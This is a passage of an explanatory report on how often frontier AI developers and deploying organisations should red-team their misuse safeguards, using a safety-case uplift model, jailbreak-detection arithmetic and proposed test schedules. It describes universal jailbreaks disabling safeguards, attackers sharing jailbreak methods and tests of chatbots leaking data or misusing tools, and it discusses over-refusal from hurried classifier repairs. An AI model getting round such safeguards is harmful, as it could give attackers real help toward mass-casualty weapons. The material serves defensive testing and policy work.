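With *d* = 0.5 and *m* = 6 months, the mean falls from 18 months to about 4.6 for annual tests, from 4.5 to 2.6 for quarterly tests, and from 1.5 to 1.2 for monthly tests. A good reporting channel therefore helps most when formal tests are rare. These gains disappear if the company ignores the reports, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave say some companies do. An outsider may also post the jailbreak publicly, and then the developer and the attackers learn of it on the same day.

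Finally, the time a bypass stays open is a poor measure of harm. A jailbreak that spreads through a criminal forum could do much more damage in a weekend than one known to a single researcher does in six months. To choose an interval well, a developer also needs to estimate how quickly an open bypass leads to harm.

### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might make that estimate. The researchers, some of whom work at AISI, wrote a safety case for an imaginary company whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The company has to argue that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold it set in advance.

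Testing starts with a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know. Red team members try to get them answered, and the company scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). It then draws a curve for each tester of requests fulfilled against hours spent getting past safeguards. The curve is more informative than the time to first jailbreak because it shows whether later answers come more easily than the first.

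Constant bans would disrupt the red team, so the company instead tells members when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. A separate team determines the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. The final curves therefore include the protection that bans provide, which many safeguard tests leave out.

An "uplift model" then converts effort into risk. Experts estimate how many people attempt an attack each year (*a*), the damage from a successful one (*D*), how long attackers are willing to work, and how the chance of success grows with time. The yearly risk is:

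risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* days of work, and *f*(*t*) describes how many attackers give up after that long. The integral is the average chance of success per attempt. To find the uplift, the company calculates this risk with the protected model available and subtracts the risk that would exist without the model.

Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days on an unprotected model. Getting past the safeguards adds *E*(*r*) days, which the company reads from the red team's curves. The attacker then needs the longer time to reach the same chance of success:

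*p*(protected model, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(unprotected model, after *r*/*Q* days)

Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that a project needs 100 answers from a model at five a day, which takes 20 days, and that safeguards add another 40 days. Of 20 people who try each year, half would persist for 20 days but only a tenth for 60. If 2 per cent of those who finish succeed, the unprotected model would be involved in one success every five years on average, and the protected model in one every 25. If someone then publishes a jailbreak that cuts the extra 40 days to one, the protection almost disappears, even though the developer has changed nothing.

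### How continuing tests tell the developer when to act

Because a new jailbreak can suddenly make the estimate wrong, Clymer and colleagues have the company keep testing after release. Its red team may spend months at a time searching for jailbreaks, follow social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker could. The company puts each new result into the uplift model. If the forecast approaches the threshold, the company has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the AI model.

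To check whether monthly testing is frequent enough, the researchers simulated a sudden failure in which a universal jailbreak made all the safeguards useless. Risk took three months to cross the threshold because the simulated attackers still needed time to finish their projects.

That figure can be combined with the interval model. If risk crosses the threshold after three months and a repair takes one, the company has two months to notice the jailbreak. Even a perfect quarterly test would be too late in a third of cases, because the wait for the next test is equally likely to be anything from zero to three months. If each test finds half of all bypasses, monthly tests would miss a quarter of them in two months. Weekly tests would miss fewer than one in 200 if the tests were independent, but tests based on a fixed suite are not.

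Clymer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They generally recommend continuous testing, possibly through a bounty, because a company that tests periodically has to guess how its curves will change between tests, which they consider very difficult.

Companies should not copy these numbers into a real policy, because the researchers call the one-month limit arbitrary and the three-month delay comes from example settings. Their method is still valuable because it makes a company write down how quickly it must react and lets others challenge the inputs.

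### Whether the assumptions hold

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. This works better for some assumptions than for others.

The case covers novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. It assumes the model adds no significant risk by any other route. It excludes organised groups and trained scientists, who appear in several of the real cases of misuse. A trained group may need only a few answers, and the researchers acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm.

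The model also treats attempts as independent, but in practice attackers teach one another. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast page, describes Boko Haram cells training each other to jailbreak chatbots. One cell may spend weeks finding a method that the next can learn in an afternoon. The average effort of separate red-teamers would therefore overstate the effort later cells need. Letting the red team buy and share jailbreaks reduces this error, though it can't reproduce the training attackers give each other in private.

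In the simulation, the published jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack. That seems optimistic, since an easy method could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. More attempts would bring the risk to the threshold sooner and leave the company less time to react.

Another assumption is that an attacker benefits from only a fixed number of answers a day. This was reasonable for a chatbot advising someone in a laboratory, but it fits poorly with an AI agent that carries out hundreds of steps in a cyberattack unattended. Clymer and colleagues say that a developer probably couldn't respond in time to threats that move this fast, and leave them as an open problem. Their one-month grace period is therefore a possible starting point for biological weapons, which take an attacker months of physical work, but not for cyberattacks.

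In the uplift model, AI also helps only by saving time. An AI that explains why an experiment failed may let a novice succeed where no amount of extra time would have been enough. The developer can allow for this by assuming a larger time saving, but nobody has good data on how much larger it should be.

If very cautious inputs push the estimate over the threshold every few weeks without any real danger, staff may stop taking it seriously, and the company will keep restricting customers for no benefit. Clymer and colleagues call this "crying wolf". Their model is therefore more reliable for comparing situations, such as the risk before and after a new jailbreak, than for calculating how many people are likely to be harmed.

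### What frequent testing costs

Automated attacks are fairly cheap. FAR.AI spent a few thousand dollars on random search against each of the two weaker models, not counting the cost of the staff who built and ran the system. A large developer could afford to repeat a test of that size every week.

Expert time is scarcer because few people have the necessary skill. Four specialists who spend six weeks on each of four rounds a year would use 96 working weeks, about the full-time work of two people. A company that books specialists for routine checks has fewer available when a new kind of attack appears. Long projects can also become dull. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying bonuses to testers who find more and replacing those who do much worse than their peers.

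Tests that get past the safeguards produce dangerous text, so more testing means more of it to protect. A developer can limit the damage from a leak by restricting who sees the answers and deleting them after grading. It can also replace the most dangerous questions with harmless ones of similar difficulty, although testers may find the answers to those elsewhere. A red team that has already obtained an answer knows what to look for next time, so later rounds need new questions, which specialists have to write and check.

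Frequent tests also cause false alarms. Suppose a team investigates any weekly result that an unchanged system would produce 5 per cent of the time. It can expect two or three false alarms a year from one measure, and 13 if it tracks five domains separately. Rerunning the test before changing anything would remove most of them.

The public is most likely to notice hurried repairs. In June 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users "may experience more false positives" as the company refined its classifiers against new threats. The remark concerned Fable 5's restrictions on helping to develop AI models, but the classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report also produced more false positives. In biology, Anthropic expected many false refusals when it launched Fable 5, and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. It took about two months to release the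 update that removed most of those refusals.

xAI takes a different view and rates the danger of refusing legitimate biology as equal to the danger of aiding misuse. That is hard to accept for the few requests that could lead to mass casualties. It is more reasonable for routine work, where a blocked outbreak investigation could also cost lives. Companies on both sides of this argument should include harmless requests in every test and decide beforehand how many extra refusals they will tolerate from a repair. A temporary filter should also have an expiry date, so that staff have to justify keeping it.

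These costs are a reason to run cheap tests often and expensive ones less often. They do not justify testing only once a year when a model could help someone kill large numbers of people, because that could leave a weakness in the safeguards undetected for many extra months, which matters far more than saving a few weeks of specialists' time.

### A schedule for a frontier developer

The following schedule is for a company whose hosted model could give significant help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. It is a judgement based on the calculations above, not an established standard.

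| When | Test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change to the model, filters or access rules | Regression suite on every affected configuration | Finds faults the change has created before customers are exposed |
| Every week | Regression suite on the live service, with about a quarter of the attacks new | Finds unnoticed changes and attacks that have begun to work |
| Continuously | Open bounty, monitoring of public forums, and reproduction of credible reports within two days | Finds attacks that the company's own testers did not think of |
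| Every three months, and before each major release | Expert red team with inside information | Finds new techniques and harder bypasses |
| Every year | Attack on the complete service, including bans and identity checks, with a rehearsal of restricting access | Tests the layers and decisions that other tests leave out |

A quarterly red team that found 80 per cent of bypasses would take 2.25 months on average to find one, which is longer than the two months available in the safety-case example. The weekly tests and the bounty therefore have to find some bypasses sooner. At least one red team a year should consist of people who have not tested the system before, since the same people are likely to overlook the same things.

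After every repair, someone other than the person who made it should try variations of the original attack. CAISI provided this kind of outside check when it tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards. The developer should also rerun the harmless requests on the same day. No practical testing interval is short enough for cyberattacks, where harm can follow within hours, so the developer also needs automatic monitoring and the authority to switch off a feature immediately.

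A developer could reduce expert testing of an older model once freely available models give equally good help, because bypassing its safeguards would then add less danger. It should test more often when a model's capabilities jump, when a red team breaks the system unusually quickly, or when repairs take longer than planned. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report how they reassess safeguards after new findings. A simple start would be to publish the date of each test round, the configuration tested and the repair time.

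### A lighter schedule for organisations that use someone else's model

A hospital, bank or shop that builds a chatbot on another company's model has fewer specialists and less control than the supplier. It usually can't inspect the supplier's classifiers, and has no good reason to collect answers about weapons. The supplier should test both, and the customer should ask for recent results for the exact configuration it is buying. The customer's own tests should focus on what it has added, such as instructions, documents and connections to other software.

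For a low-risk chatbot, a reasonable schedule would be:

- **Before launch:** test the complete product, including attempts to make it reveal private data or misuse its tools.
- **Every month:** run about 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones through the live product.
- **After a visible change:** repeat the monthly test when the supplier announces a new version, or when the organisation adds a tool, a data source or a new group of users.
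- **Every year:** have someone outside the project try to get past the safeguards for a few days.
- **At any time:** give users a way to report failures, and pass serious ones to the supplier.

The monthly test matters because of unannounced changes like the one in Grok 4.6. A hundred requests are enough to reveal a broad failure. If 5 per cent of harmful requests now get through, the test has a more than 99 per cent chance of catching at least one. If only 1 per cent get through, the chance is about 63 per cent, so a clean result doesn't rule out rare failures. The organisation should get the supplier's permission first, since a batch of harmful requests could otherwise get its account suspended.

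An organisation that runs an open-weight model itself has to do more. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro points out that people can reuse one fixed attack on many requests. Davies also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The organisation should therefore test its own filters whenever someone publishes a jailbreak for its model, because the supplier can't repair the organisation's copy. If the chatbot handles biology, hacking or other dangerous subjects, or can act on important systems, the organisation needs specialists to test it every quarter and someone with the authority to take it offline.
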